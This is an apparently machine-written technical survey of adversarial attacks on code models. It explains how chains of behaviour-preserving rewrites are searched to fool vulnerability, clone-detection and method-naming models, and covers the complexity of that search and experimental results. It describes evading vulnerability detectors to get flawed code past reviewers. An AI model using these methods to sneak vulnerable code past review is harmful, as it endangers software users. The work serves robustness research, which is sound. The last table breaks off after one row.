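# Searching chains of structural program rewrites for inputs that fool code models

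## Rewriting a program without changing what it does

Programmers can write the same computation in many ways. For example, turning a for-loop into a while-loop, swapping two unrelated lines or renaming a variable doesn't change a program's results. A *code model* is a machine-learning model that takes program text, or a structure derived from it, and outputs a label, a summary or code. Ideally, its answer stays the same across all these versions. Sometimes it changes, and researchers have built attacks that look for such changes. The attacks rewrite a program, run the model on the result, and repeat until the answer is wrong. Many of them apply several rewrites in a row, and much of the difficulty is in choosing which rewrites to apply, where and in what order.

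Anyone can propose a change to a public GitHub project. If the maintainers screen proposals with a model that flags vulnerable code, an attacker has a reason to look for a version of a vulnerable function that the model doesn't flag. *NatGVD* (Rath, Qi and colleagues, 2025) builds its attack around this scenario. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) aims to find a model's errors and then train the model on them. In both cases the attacker changes only the input. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) classes such attacks as *evasion attacks* and distinguishes them from poisoning attacks, which tamper with the training.

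### What the models do

Four tasks come up again and again. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *CodeXGLUE*, defined three of them for a benchmark collection whose datasets many attack papers use:

- **Clone detection** asks whether two pieces of code do the same thing. The usual data are pairs of Java fragments from a set called BigCloneBench.
- **Vulnerability detection** asks whether a function contains a flaw that someone could use to attack the software. The Devign dataset has 27,318 hand-labelled C functions from two open-source projects, QEMU and FFmpeg.
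- **Summarisation** asks for a comment in plain language.

In the fourth, **method naming**, the model must predict a function's hidden name from its body. Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, give a typical failure. A model correctly predicted the name `compareTo` for a Java method, but predicted `getCount` after they renamed one variable from `other` to `var0`.

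The correct answers in these tasks don't depend on how the programmer wrote the loop. Authorship attribution, where the model predicts who wrote a program, is different because the programmer's style is the evidence, and a rewrite changes it.

Most of the *victim models* (the code models under attack) are small by today's standards. Even Duan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, attacked CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5, which date from 2020 and 2021.

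### Tokens, trees and graphs

The effect of a rewrite on a model depends on the form in which the model receives the program. Language models receive a sequence of *tokens*, short pieces of text that a tokenizer cuts according to frequency and without regard to grammar. The cuts can be arbitrary. In an example from *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025), one tokenizer split `.factorial` into `.factor` and `ial`, but with a space after the dot it produced the dot and the whole word `factorial`. *TokDrift* tested nine language models on edits to spacing and the casing of names, which leave every statement in place. The best of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 6.09% of the inputs that the edits altered.

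Other models start from the *abstract syntax tree*, in which inner nodes stand for constructs such as loops and conditions, and leaves hold names and constants. *code2vec* (2018) predicts method names by breaking this tree into paths and learning a vector for the whole collection. A third group uses graphs. A *control-flow graph* links each statement to those that can run next, and a *data-dependency graph* links the statement that sets a variable's value to those that use it.

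Rath and colleagues' results suggest that the form in which a model is given code matters a good deal. One structural rewrite at one place got 7.30% of correctly flagged vulnerabilities past UniXcoder, whose pre-training includes syntax trees, and 1.81% past LineVul, which uses only tokens. For three detectors built on graph neural networks, the rate was between 17.73% and 39.34%, but they were tested on a different dataset, so the comparison between UniXcoder and LineVul is cleaner.

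### One function, five rewrites

The following Java function counts the elements of an array that lie above a threshold `t`.

```java
int countAbove(int[] a, int t) {
    int count = 0;
    int n = a.length;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        if (a[i] > t) {
            count++;
        }
    }
    return count;
}
```

A *rewrite* is a change to the source code that is meant to preserve the program's behaviour. Each of the five rewrites below is applied separately to the original function.

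*Loop conversion* replaces the for-loop with a while-loop. The counter's starting value moves above the loop and its increment moves to the end of the body.

```java
    int i = 0;
    while (i < n) {
        if (a[i] > t) {
            count++;
        }
        i++;
    }
```

*Statement reordering* swaps the two declarations, which is safe because neither line uses what the other sets.

```java
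    int n = a.length;
    int count = 0;
```

*Condition inversion* negates the test and exchanges the branches. The original has no else-branch, so the first branch ends up empty.

```java
        if (!(a[i] > t)) {
        } else {
            count++;
        }
```

A programmer would more likely write `if (a[i] <= t) continue;` and put `count++` on the next line. That works in the for-loop, but combining rewrites can break it. After loop conversion, the `continue` would skip `i++` and the program could run forever.

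*Dead-code insertion* adds something with no effect on the result, here a variable that nothing uses. Other versions put statements inside `if (false)`.

```java
    int spare = 0;
    return count;
```

*Renaming* replaces a name consistently, here `count` with `size`.

```java
    int size = 0;
    // ...
            size++;
    // ...
    return size;
```

The first four are *structural rewrites*, which change statements, their order or the control flow. The literature has many more. Rath and colleagues also split a long assignment into steps and turn `a > b` into `b < a`. They avoid dead code, arguing that reviewers and analysis tools spot it easily. Duan and colleagues use dead code but ask a language model to write it, in one to four lines that resemble a developer's temporary checks.

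### Sites, holes and chains

A *site* is a place in a program where a given rewrite fits. `countAbove` has one site each for loop conversion, reordering and inversion. It has five for renaming (`a`, `t`, `count`, `n` and `i`, not counting the function's own name) and eight gaps between statements where a dead declaration could go, for a total of sixteen sites in ten lines. Some places look like sites but are not. For example, Rath and colleagues' tool does not swap the sides of a comparison such as `f() < x`, because calling `f` might change `x`.

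Some rewrites also leave a *hole*, a free choice such as the new name in a renaming or the name of an inserted variable. The term comes from *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020), which applies the rewrites with holes in them and fills the holes afterwards. What fills a hole can determine whether the model is fooled. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019), the code2vec model named a sorting function `sort` with 98.54% confidence. Adding one unused variable called `upperhexdigits`, a name few people would have guessed, made the model predict `escape` with 100% confidence. An attacker therefore has to choose both which sites to change and what to put there, as *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations* (Srikant, Liu and colleagues, 2021) points out.

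The table shows how each rewrite changes `countAbove`. The syntax tree entries follow Rabin and colleagues, except the one for condition inversion, which was not among their six rewrites.

| Rewrite | Syntax tree | Control flow and data dependencies | Hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop conversion | Nodes disappear and new ones appear | Almost the same, since the same steps run in the same order | None |
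| Statement reordering | Two subtrees trade places | Two statements run in the other order; dependencies stay | None |
| Condition inversion | A "not" node appears and the branches trade places | The true and false exits of the test trade places | None |
| Dead-code insertion | A few nodes appear | One statement appears that nothing depends on | What to insert |
| Renaming | Only leaves change | Same shape, different labels | The new name |

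So a rewrite can change one representation of a program greatly and another very little. For example, loop conversion restructures the syntax tree but barely changes the control flow.

A *chain* is a series of rewrites applied in sequence to the same program, and its length, *k*, is the number of rewrites in it. One rewrite can create sites for the next. After loop conversion, `int i = 0;` stands on its own line directly below `int n = a.length;`, so a further rewrite can swap the two lines, which was not possible in the original function. In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) used a chain of length two, turning a for-loop into a while-loop and then replacing C++ stream output with a call to `printf`. Together, the two changes moved the program's attribution from one programmer to another. Theorists reason about an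 idealised attacker, the *k-adversary*, who always finds the most damaging chain of length *k*, whereas real attackers have to search for damaging chains.

### Scores, queries and success

A search needs some way to tell a promising candidate from a useless one. The *score* is the number it tries to push down or up, usually the victim model's confidence in the correct answer. In Duan and colleagues' notation, for a program $x$ with correct label $y$, the score is

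$$A(x) = p(y \mid x),$$

and the attack succeeds once some other label gets the highest probability. Suppose a model is 90% confident that `countAbove` is free of vulnerabilities, and that loop conversion brings this down to 70%. The answer is still right, but the search has learnt that loop conversion may be worth keeping. Each run of the victim model on one candidate program is a *query*, and queries are the usual measure of cost.

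The *attack success rate* is the share of inputs the model originally handled correctly for which the search finds a rewritten version that causes an error. If a model gets 60% of its inputs right and an attack succeeds on half of those, the attack success rate is 50% and the accuracy under attack is 30%. Rath and colleagues' *evasion rate* is similar but counts only vulnerable functions that the model had flagged. Their attacker may also try many versions of each function, so the rate is more informative when reported with the number of queries.

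Success is harder to define for summaries. Duan and colleagues use BLEU-4, which measures a summary's overlap with a reference summary, and count an attack as successful when the score falls to zero, meaning that the two texts share no four-word sequence. They exclude inputs that scored zero before the attack. This rule could still count an accurate summary in different words as an error, so success rates on summarisation are less trustworthy than those on classification.

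### What the attacker can see

Attackers differ in how much they learn from a query, and this largely settles which search methods are open to them.

Some attackers have the model itself and can compute *gradients*, which measure how a small change in the numerical input would raise or lower the model's loss (its measure of error). Yefet and colleagues' attack requires this access. That is a demanding requirement, but they note that an attacker without access could train an imitation on the original model's answers, attack the imitation, and hope that the attack also works on the original.

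Other attackers see only *confidence scores*. Quiring and colleagues assume an attacker who submits source code and gets back a score for every possible author, without knowing the features or the learning algorithm. Duan and colleagues assume much the same for classification. For summarisation, their attacker computes a score by comparing the generated text with the reference summary. Because this requires having the reference, they present their work more as robustness testing than as a simulation of a real attack.

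Attackers with the least access see only the model's final output. In Rath and colleagues' scenario, the detector returns only "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable". A rewrite that cuts the model's confidence from 99% to 51% then produces the same output as one that has no effect, so the attacker cannot tell that the search is close to succeeding. The researchers' tool generates candidates systematically and checks whether any fools the detector.

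### Why the search is discrete

Image classifiers are easier to attack than code models because a pixel can become slightly brighter, so the attacker can compute a gradient and take a small step in the direction that most increases the model's error. A program can't be changed slightly from a for-loop towards a while-loop. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that the space of tree rewrites is therefore not differentiable, and even an attacker who has the whole model cannot follow a gradient from one rewrite to the next.

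The name that fills a hole, by contrast, is one choice from a fixed vocabulary, so the attacker can represent it as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The gradient with respect to that vector indicates which other name would do the most harm. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore enumerate the sequences of rewrites and use the gradient to fill the holes.

Srikant and colleagues push the gradient a step further and use it to choose sites as well. They write the altered program as

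$$P' = (1 - z)\cdot P + z \cdot u,$$

where $P$ is the original sequence of tokens, $u$ holds the replacements, and each entry of $z$ is 1 if the attacker changes that site and 0 if not. They then let the entries of $z$ and $u$ take any value between 0 and 1, optimise by gradient, and sample a real program from the result. This is a clever way round the problem, but it works because their edits replace or insert tokens at known positions. Loop conversion deletes some tokens and moves others, all at once, and the formula has no obvious place for that.

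The second obstacle is that no one can tell from the source how a rewrite will change the model's features. Quiring and colleagues call this the *problem-feature space dilemma*. Moving a single declaration down a few lines changes several features at once, such as word frequencies and the shape of a subtree. Working backwards from features is harder, since an attacker who knows which feature values would fool the model usually cannot construct a program that has them, and such a program may not exist. In Quiring and colleagues' experiments on authorship attribution, most successful attacks changed fewer than five lines of code, yet against one of the two systems tested, most of them altered about half of the features. The attacker therefore has to make the rewrite and run the model to see its effect.

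### Which rewrites researchers use

*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies from 2019 to September 2024. *Metamorphic testing* means checking a relation between outputs when the right output is unknown. For example, one can test a sine function by checking that $\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$, or a code model by checking that its answer stays the same after a rewrite. The review found 121 distinct rewrites. Renaming appears in 86.5% of the studies, dead-code insertion in 64.5% and control-flow changes such as loop conversion in 58%. These shares overlap because most studies use several kinds of rewrite.

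These figures measure popularity, and the reviewers say the most popular changes are favoured largely because they are easy to implement and unlikely to break the program. The categories only roughly match the structural rewrites above. Reordering, for example, falls partly under control flow and partly under "trivial" changes, which 36% of the studies use.

The most common approach in the review is to apply a fixed or random set of rewrites in a single pass, without using the model's response to choose the next one. Searches guided by that feedback are less common, and Asgari and colleagues list how several rewrites interact in sequence as an open question.

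## How many chains there are and how hard the best one is to find

### The k-adversary

Ramakrishnan and colleagues define the k-adversary by what it maximises. Each rewrite $t$ takes a program and a parameter $r$, which fills the rewrite's hole, and returns a new program. A chain $q$ of length $k$ is a list of rewrites $t_1, \ldots, t_k$ together with their fillings $r_1, \ldots, r_k$. Applying it to a program $x$ gives

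$$q(x) = t_k(r_k, \ldots t_2(r_2, t_1(r_1, x))).$$

Let $\mathcal{Q}^k$ be the set of all chains of length $k$. For a model with weights $w$ and a program $x$ whose correct answer is $y$, the k-adversary solves

$$\max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}^k} L(w, q(x), y),$$

where $L$ is the model's loss. If the loss is simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a maximum of 0 means that no attacker limited to the same rewrites and the same $k$ can succeed. Chains in $\mathcal{Q}^k$ have exactly $k$ rewrites, but adding a rewrite that does nothing brings in the shorter ones too.

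The obvious way to find the maximum is to try every sequence of $k$ rewrites, fill the holes in each as well as possible, and keep the result that is worst for the model. With $|\mathcal{T}|$ rewrites to choose from, this means filling holes for $|\mathcal{T}|^k$ sequences.

### Counting chains

Ramakrishnan and colleagues wrote eight rewrites, which gives $8^5 = 32{,}768$ chains of length five. Quiring and colleagues wrote 36, and their search looks up to five rewrites ahead at a time. There are $36^5$, or about 60 million, chains of length five.

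Holes make the number of chains far larger. Seven of Ramakrishnan and colleagues' eight rewrites have a hole, and their models have an input vocabulary of 15,000 words. If any of these words can fill a hole, each step offers $7 \times 15{,}000 + 1 = 105{,}001$ options, and five steps offer about $1.3 \times 10^{25}$. Even a single rewrite can have too many results to enumerate. Renaming all $n$ arguments of a function has roughly $|V|^n$ possible results, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. That is 225 million for `countAbove`, which has two arguments, and about $5 \times 10^{16}$ for a function with four.

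In another respect, the figure of 32,768 is too low. In both tools, a chain specifies the kinds of rewrite but not where to apply them. If several places fit, the tool picks one at random. In `countAbove`, the short chain "insert a dead declaration, then rename a variable" could put the declaration in any of eight gaps and rename any of at least five names, so it can produce at least 40 different programs, not counting the choice of new name. An attacker who tried each of the 32,768 chains once would still miss most of the programs the chains can produce.

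### Many chains, few programs

Different chains can also lead to the same program. The four structural rewrites of `countAbove` shown earlier (loop conversion, swapping the two declarations, condition inversion, and inserting the unused variable `spare`) each have one fixed site, and none disturbs the site of another. They therefore *commute*, meaning that the attacker can apply them in any order and get the same program. If the attacker uses each at most once, there is one empty chain, 4 chains of length one, 12 of length two, 24 of length three and 24 of length four, or 65 chains in total. But the final program depends only on which of the four rewrites the attacker used, so there are only $2^4 = 16$ possible final programs.

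The number of chains grows much faster than the number of programs. Renaming `count` to `size` also commutes with the other four rewrites, and including it gives 326 chains and 32 programs. Ten such rewrites would give nearly 9.9 million chains and 1,024 programs.

*Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020) represents programs as nodes in a graph and rewrites as arrows between them. A chain is a path through this graph, and the attacker cares about which programs the paths can reach. The number of reachable programs can grow exponentially with the number of rewrites, but it is often much smaller than the number of paths.

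The order of some rewrites matters. For example, an attacker can swap `int i = 0;` with `int n = a.length;` only after converting the loop, so one who assumed that order never matters would miss the resulting program.

### One bit per site

Another way to describe the search space is to list the sites in the original program and decide whether to change each one. *Challenging Machine Learning-based Clone Detectors via Semantic-preserving Code Transformations* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) presents CloneGen, a tool that does this with a string of bits. CloneGen has 15 rewrites, and a 1 in the string means that it applies the matching rewrite at that site.

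Their example is a short C program that works out how many notes of each denomination make up a sum of money. It has 45 sites:

- 18 constants that the tool can replace with an arithmetic expression,
- 5 variable names,
- 5 blocks that can take junk code,
- 4 for-loops, 4 comparisons and 4 increments such as `i++`,
- 2 declarations that the tool can split, 2 places for reordering statements, and 1 `+=`.

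That makes $2^{45}$, or about 35 trillion, variants of a program that fits on half a page.

Unlike a chain of rewrite types, the bits specify the exact site of each rewrite, and they represent each set of changes once rather than once for every order. But they can't represent three things that a chain can: the order of rewrites, repeated rewrites (such as two pieces of junk code in one block), and rewrites at sites that an earlier rewrite creates. Those new sites have no bits because the tool counts the sites before it changes anything. For example, one of the 15 rewrites splits `int b=0;` into `int b;` and `b=0;`. Reordering could then move the new assignment, but the string has no bit for that move because the assignment wasn't a separate statement in the original program.

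The bits also don't record how holes are filled. When CloneGen rewrites a constant, it replaces it with a difference of two numbers, one of them picked from 10 to 1,000. This gives 991 ways to carry out the same bit, so $2^{45}$ is an undercount in this respect.

Srikant and colleagues also use an on/off vector, but they allow at most $k$ sites to change. This cap makes a big difference. With 45 sites and at most five changes, the 35 trillion selections shrink to

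$$\sum_{j=0}^{5} \binom{45}{j} = 1{,}385{,}980.$$

Each selected site then multiplies the count by the size of the vocabulary, as before.

### Why the best chain can be hard to find

A problem can have a huge search space and still be easy to solve. There are astronomically many routes between two cities, yet a navigation system finds the shortest one in moments. Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that the k-adversary's problem is *PSPACE-hard*, which makes a similar shortcut unlikely. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the input size, however long it takes. It contains NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most researchers believe that it is larger. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE.

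The proof starts from a problem about finite automata. A *deterministic finite automaton* is a simple machine with a fixed set of states. It begins in a start state and reads a word letter by letter. The current state and the next letter determine which state it moves to, and it accepts the word if it ends in one of its accepting states. Given $m$ automata over the same alphabet, is there a word that all of them accept? Dexter Kozen proved in 1977 that this question is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is PSPACE-hard and also lies in PSPACE. Ramakrishnan and colleagues show that anyone who could solve the k-adversary's problem could answer it:

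1. Write a program with one variable for each automaton, $v_1, \ldots, v_m$, and assign each variable the start state of its automaton.
2. Allow one rewrite with a hole. The hole takes a letter of the alphabet, and the rewrite replaces every assigned state with the state to which that automaton moves on reading the letter. Also allow a rewrite that does nothing.
3. Let the loss be 1 if every variable has an accepting state assigned to it, and 0 otherwise.
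4. A chain of $k$ rewrites now spells out a word of at most $k$ letters, because the steps that do nothing add no letter. The loss at the end is 1 exactly when all $m$ automata accept this word.
5. Set $k = n^m$, where $n$ is the number of states in the largest automaton. Together, the automata can be in at most $n^m$ combinations of states. A shortest accepted word never passes through the same combination twice, since one could cut out the loop and get a shorter word. So if there is an accepted word at all, there is one that fits within $k$ letters.

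The k-adversary's maximum is therefore 1 if the automata accept a common word and 0 if they don't.

In a small example, the alphabet has a single letter and there are two automata. One has two states and accepts words of odd length. The other has three states and accepts words whose length leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The program starts as `v1 = 0; v2 = 0;`, and successive rewrites change (v1, v2) to (1, 1), (0, 2), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2). Only the last pair is accepting for both automata, so the shortest successful chain has length five. Adding three automata that track word length modulo 5, 7 and 11, each accepting only in its last state, brings the total number of states to just 28 but increases the length of the shortest successful chain to 2,309.

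Wang and colleagues prove a companion theorem for an attacker with no limit on chain length. Their programs are strings of $d$ bits, so a chain can pass through as many as $2^d$ programs. Deciding whether a chain can reach a program that the model gets wrong is then a standard problem in model checking, the automatic verification of hardware and software, and is also PSPACE-hard.

### What the theorem leaves open

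The theorem's most important limit is the chain length. With ten automata of ten states each, the chain length $k = n^m$ is ten billion. Experiments in this field use chains of about five, so the theorem does not directly apply to them.

The proof also uses a step that is not a rewrite in the sense used here, because changing `v1 = 0` to `v1 = 1` produces a different program. This flaw looks repairable by storing each automaton's state in the variable's name. The rewrite would then change `v1_0` to `v1_1`, which preserves the program's behaviour, and the rest of the argument would still hold. But this renaming would allow only the name for the automaton's next state. With ordinary renaming, the attacker could write in the accepting names directly and finish in $m$ steps. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from unusual restrictions on which rewrites are available, and real rewrites are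 usually more flexible.

The loss in the proof is 0 everywhere except at the target, so it doesn't show whether the search is getting closer. A small neural network could compute such a function, so the problem is hard for some networks. But nobody would train that network to detect vulnerabilities, and we can infer little about CodeBERT from this kind of worst case. Real attackers who see only the final label come closest to the situation in the proof.

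### What changes when chains are shorter

The most similar problem in ordinary software engineering is *phase ordering*, where a compiler has to choose a sequence of optimisations that makes a program fast. In *On the Decidability of Phase Ordering Problem in Optimizing Compilation*, Touati and Barthou (2006) prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether any sequence brings the running time below a given bound, if the optimisations can turn some program into infinitely many others and the running time may be any computable function. The same situation arises if a model's score replaces running time and dead code can be inserted without limit. Chains of unlimited length are not enough for the proof, because, as Touati and Barthou point out, a compiler can merge and split the same loops for ever and still produce only finitely many programs.

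*Finite Automata Intersection Non-Emptiness* (Fernau, Hoffmann and Wehar, 2021) describes how the automata problem becomes easier under various restrictions. Together, these results show how much the difficulty of the search depends on chain length.

| Chain length | Worst-case difficulty | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited, and programs can keep growing | No algorithm works in general | Touati and Barthou, by analogy with compilers |
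| Unlimited, with programs of a fixed size | PSPACE-hard | Wang and colleagues |
| At most $k$, where $k$ can be exponentially large | PSPACE-hard | Ramakrishnan and colleagues |
| At most polynomial in the size of the input | NP-complete, if programs stay small | Fernau and colleagues, through the same reduction |
| Fixed, for example at five | Polynomial time, by trying everything | Counting |

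The complexity drops to NP because a reasonably short chain is easy to check by applying its rewrites and running the model once. This assumes that the program also stays reasonably small. CloneGen's conversion of a do-while loop copies the loop's body, so converting ten nested loops from the inside out would leave 1,024 copies of the innermost body.

Both groups that proved PSPACE-hardness contrast code with images, for which they describe the search for adversarial examples as NP-complete or NP-hard. Wang and colleagues suggest that the problem for code belongs to a higher class. This contrast holds only for extremely long chains. The classification gives no reason to think that code is harder than images at chain lengths an attacker could actually use.

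For a fixed $k$, brute force takes polynomial time, but the polynomial can be enormous because $k$ is the exponent. Fernau and colleagues survey known results on whether the automata problem is *fixed-parameter tractable*, meaning that any faster-than-polynomial growth in the running time depends only on a quantity expected to be small. The problem is probably not tractable in this sense when that quantity is the length of the word alone, but it is when the quantity combines the length with the size of the alphabet. In Ramakrishnan and colleagues' proof, the letters of the alphabet are the possible fillings of a hole. Short chains are therefore manageable when each rewrite has few options, but a large vocabulary makes them unmanageable even at $k = 5$. The earlier counts show the same pattern, with 32,768 chains if one ignores the holes and about $10^{25}$ if one includes them.

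### Structure that would make the search easier

The simplest structure that would help the search is commuting rewrites. If all eight of Ramakrishnan and colleagues' rewrites commuted, only the number of times the attacker used each one would matter. The 32,768 chains of length five would then produce at most 792 programs, leaving aside sites and holes. For Quiring and colleagues' 36 rewrites, 60 million chains would produce at most 658,008 programs. This reduction is useful, but it can never exceed a factor of $k!$, which is 120 for chains of five.

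The worst case also remains hard when the rewrites commute. Fernau and colleagues prove that the automata problem is still NP-complete when the order of the letters makes no difference. The counting automata above are an example, since they have only one letter and so no order to choose.

Compiler research suggests a way to use partial independence between rewrites. Compiler optimisations create and destroy opportunities for one another much as rewrites do, and Jantz's *Understanding Optimization Phase Interactions to Reduce the Phase Order Search Space* cites search spaces of more than $15^{32}$ sequences. Jantz separated the optimisations that affect branches from the rest, because the two groups rarely interact. Searching the branch optimisations first and then the full set cut the space to a fraction of its size and still found the best-performing code.

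An attacker could try the same with, say, loop rewrites and declaration rewrites, but two rewrites that are independent as edits can still interact inside the model. Converting a loop and renaming its counter produce the same program in either order, yet a model might handle each change correctly on its own and fail when both are applied. So when rewrites commute, the attacker has fewer programs to test, but the results are no easier to predict.

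If the effects of separate changes on the model's score added up, an attacker facing CloneGen's 45 sites could query the original program once and each single change once, then apply the five most damaging changes together. That takes 46 queries, compared with 1,385,980 for trying every selection of up to five sites. The effects may not add up in real models, though *XOXO* (2025) reports that two renamings that each lower a model's confidence tend to lower it further in combination.

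The attacker also doesn't need the most damaging chain, because any error is enough. The k-adversary finds that chain, but Quiring and colleagues' search, for example, stops as soon as the model predicts the wrong author. The difficulty of the search then depends on how common successful chains are. If one chain in a thousand fools the model, random sampling needs about a thousand attempts on average, whether there are 32,768 chains or 60 million.

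Someone who wants to show that a model is robust can't stop early in this way. If 1,000 randomly chosen chains all fail, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of chains succeed. But almost a hundred of the 32,768 chains could still succeed.

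## What sampling random chains of fixed length shows

Ramakrishnan and colleagues could not run their k-adversary at length five because it would have had to try 32,768 chains on every program. Instead, they sampled ten chains of that length and, for each program, kept the one that hurt the model's performance most. They also ran the attack at length one, where there are only eight chains to try.

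The two victim models date from 2020 and predict method names. One, *seq2seq*, is a recurrent network that reads the method's text as a sequence of word pieces. The other, *code2seq*, is a successor of code2vec and samples paths through the syntax tree. The researchers trained both on two Java and two Python datasets, each cut down to 150,000 training methods and 20,000 test methods. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted words that are correct with the share of true words that the model predicted. For example, a model that predicts `count` for a method named `countAbove` gets an F1 of 67 out of 100.

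Three of the eight rewrites rename a local variable, a parameter or a field. A fourth replaces `true` or `false` with an equivalent comparison of two strings. The other four are structural rewrites that add a dead declaration inside `if (false)`, add a print statement, wrap the method body in a try/catch block, or unroll one pass of a while-loop. The set omits loop conversion, statement reordering and condition inversion. Only $4^5 = 1{,}024$ of the 32,768 chains contain only structural rewrites, so the experiment mostly measures mixtures of renaming and insertion.

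### Rewrites first, names second

Before filling any holes, the attack applies the whole chain, which gives a *program sketch*. If the chain adds dead code to `countAbove` and then renames `count`, the sketch is:

```java
int countAbove(int[] a, int t) {
    if (false) { int HOLE1 = 0; }
    int HOLE2 = 0;
    int n = a.length;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        if (a[i] > t) {
            HOLE2++;
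        }
    }
    return HOLE2;
}
```

The weaker version of the attack fills the holes with random words, while the stronger version uses gradients to choose them. It runs the model once with a placeholder in each hole, averages the gradient over all occurrences of a name like `HOLE2`, and gives each hole a different word.

This single step estimates the best word for one hole while the others still contain placeholders, so it can miss words that hurt the model's performance only in combination. Longer chains create more opportunities for such misses.

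Both versions then run the model on every completed program and keep the one with the highest loss. So even the "random" attack uses feedback from the model, but only for this final selection.

### Longer chains against better names

The table gives the F1 scores of the normally trained models.

| Model and dataset | Clean | Random names, k=1 | Random names, k=5 | Gradient names, k=1 | Gradient names, k=5 |
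|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq, java-small | 37.8 | 29.5 | 18.8 | 23.3 | 11.5 |
| seq2seq, CodeSearchNet Java | 32.3 | 23.5 | 15.9 | 17.2 | 9.8 |
| seq2seq, CodeSearchNet Python | 28.9 | 21.7 | 15.2 | 16.2 | 10.4 |
| seq2seq, Py150 | 34.3 | 29.3 | 25.2 | 22.0 | 16.5 |
| code2seq, java-small | 41.4 | 29.5 | 24.4 | 24.6 | 15.5 |
| code2seq, CodeSearchNet Java | 39.2 | 27.3 | 22.0 | 19.6 | 12.1 |
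| code2seq, CodeSearchNet Python | 37.4 | 25.0 | 22.8 | 21.0 | 15.6 |
| code2seq, Py150 | 39.7 | 28.7 | 24.4 | 23.7 | 18.2 |

For seq2seq on CodeSearchNet Java, one rewrite with a random name lowers F1 from 32.3 to 23.5. Compared with that score, five rewrites with random names lower F1 by another 7.6 points, and one rewrite with a name chosen by gradient lowers it by 6.3. Five rewrites with names chosen by gradient lower it by 13.7, almost exactly the sum of those two drops.

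Averaged over the eight rows, longer chains lower the models' scores by 5.7 points and better names lower them by 5.9, so the two improvements are about equally valuable. Ramakrishnan and colleagues say that one rewrite with a well-chosen name is often a stronger attack than five with random names. This holds in four of the eight rows for normally trained models.

However, the effects of length and names are hard to separate, because a longer chain also has more holes. Seven of the eight rewrites leave one, so a random chain of five leaves 4.4 on average, and the attacker can insert four or five words into the program instead of one. This may be why the two improvements together lowered code2seq's score by 12.3 points on average, more than the 9.6 points their separate effects add up to. The one rewrite without a hole, unrolling a while-loop, had no effect on seq2seq by itself, although the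 researchers report that it strengthened other rewrites when combined with them. A cleaner test of length would use only rewrites that leave no holes.

### Ten chains out of 32,768

The comparison between k=1 and k=5 is confounded because the attack searches a different share of the possible chains at each length. It tries every rewrite at length one, but only ten chains, or 0.03% of them, at length five. The k=1 scores are therefore close to what a true 1-adversary would achieve, though not exact, because each rewrite picks its site at random and the gradient step is approximate. A true 5-adversary must do at least as much damage as the ten sampled chains, but we can't determine from this experiment how much more it would do.

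The design is much fairer as a comparison of attacks with similar budgets. Testing eight single rewrites per program takes nearly as many queries as testing ten chains, and the longer chains clearly do more harm. A random chain of five contains 3.9 different rewrites on average, and the chance that a given rewrite appears in none of the ten chains is about 0.1%. The rewrite that works best alone is therefore almost always in the sample, alongside other rewrites.

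Choosing the rewrite separately for each program increases the damage even at length one. On java-small, the most damaging single rewrite lowered seq2seq's score by 9.4 points when applied to every program, while picking the worst of the eight for each program lowered it by 14.5. At length five, the attacker has far more chains to choose from but tries only a tiny fraction of them.

The researchers checked whether sampling more chains would help. They ran the test on CodeSearchNet Java, using a seq2seq model they had trained to resist single rewrites. The model's F1 on unmodified programs was 37.8.

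| Chains sampled | F1 under attack | Further drop |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.7 | |
| 20 | 28.5 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 27.9 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 27.6 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 27.4 | 0.2 |

They concluded that the strength of the attack "saturates very quickly" and settled on sampling ten chains. The gains do shrink, and if they kept halving, F1 would level off at about 27.2. But "saturates" is too strong a word when the largest sample, 50 chains, is only 0.15% of all 32,768. Doubling the sample from 10 to 20 chains lowered F1 by 1.2 points, and doubling it again to 40 lowered it by another 0.9. Going from 50 chains to all 32,768 would take more than nine further doublings. If each lowered F1 by another 0.9 points, it would end up around 19. That is probably too pessimistic, since the drop per doubling was already shrinking, but five measurements can't rule out a final F1 between 19 and 27.2.

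There is also reason to expect a long tail of programs on which few chains fool the model. Suppose that for some programs, one chain in ten works. Ten samples would find such a chain for 65% of these programs, and fifty samples for 99.5%. For other programs, perhaps only one chain in a thousand works, so ten samples would find one for 1% of them and fifty samples for 5%. If a fifth of all programs were of this harder kind, going from ten samples to fifty would break less than one more hard program for every hundred programs tested. The curve would therefore look flat once the easier programs had been broken, even though most of the successful chains for the harder ones had not been found.

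Even within the measured range, stopping at ten samples weakens the attack. It lowered F1 by 8.1 points with ten samples and by 10.4 with fifty, so the smaller sample missed more than a fifth of the drop found with the larger one. The check also covered only one model, a resistant one, and the normally trained models could behave differently.

### What trying every chain would cost

Sampling stopped at ten variants per program to limit running time. For code2seq, producing ten variants of each of 20,000 programs took 10 minutes for the sketches and 120 minutes for the gradient step. Running the model on the results took another 60 minutes, for a total of 190 minutes, or about 0.06 seconds per variant.

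The times below are extrapolated from that figure by assuming that time grows in proportion to the number of chains. They apply to one code2seq model on one dataset. Shorter chains would probably take a little less time than shown, since they have fewer holes to fill.

| Chain length | Chains | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2.5 hours |
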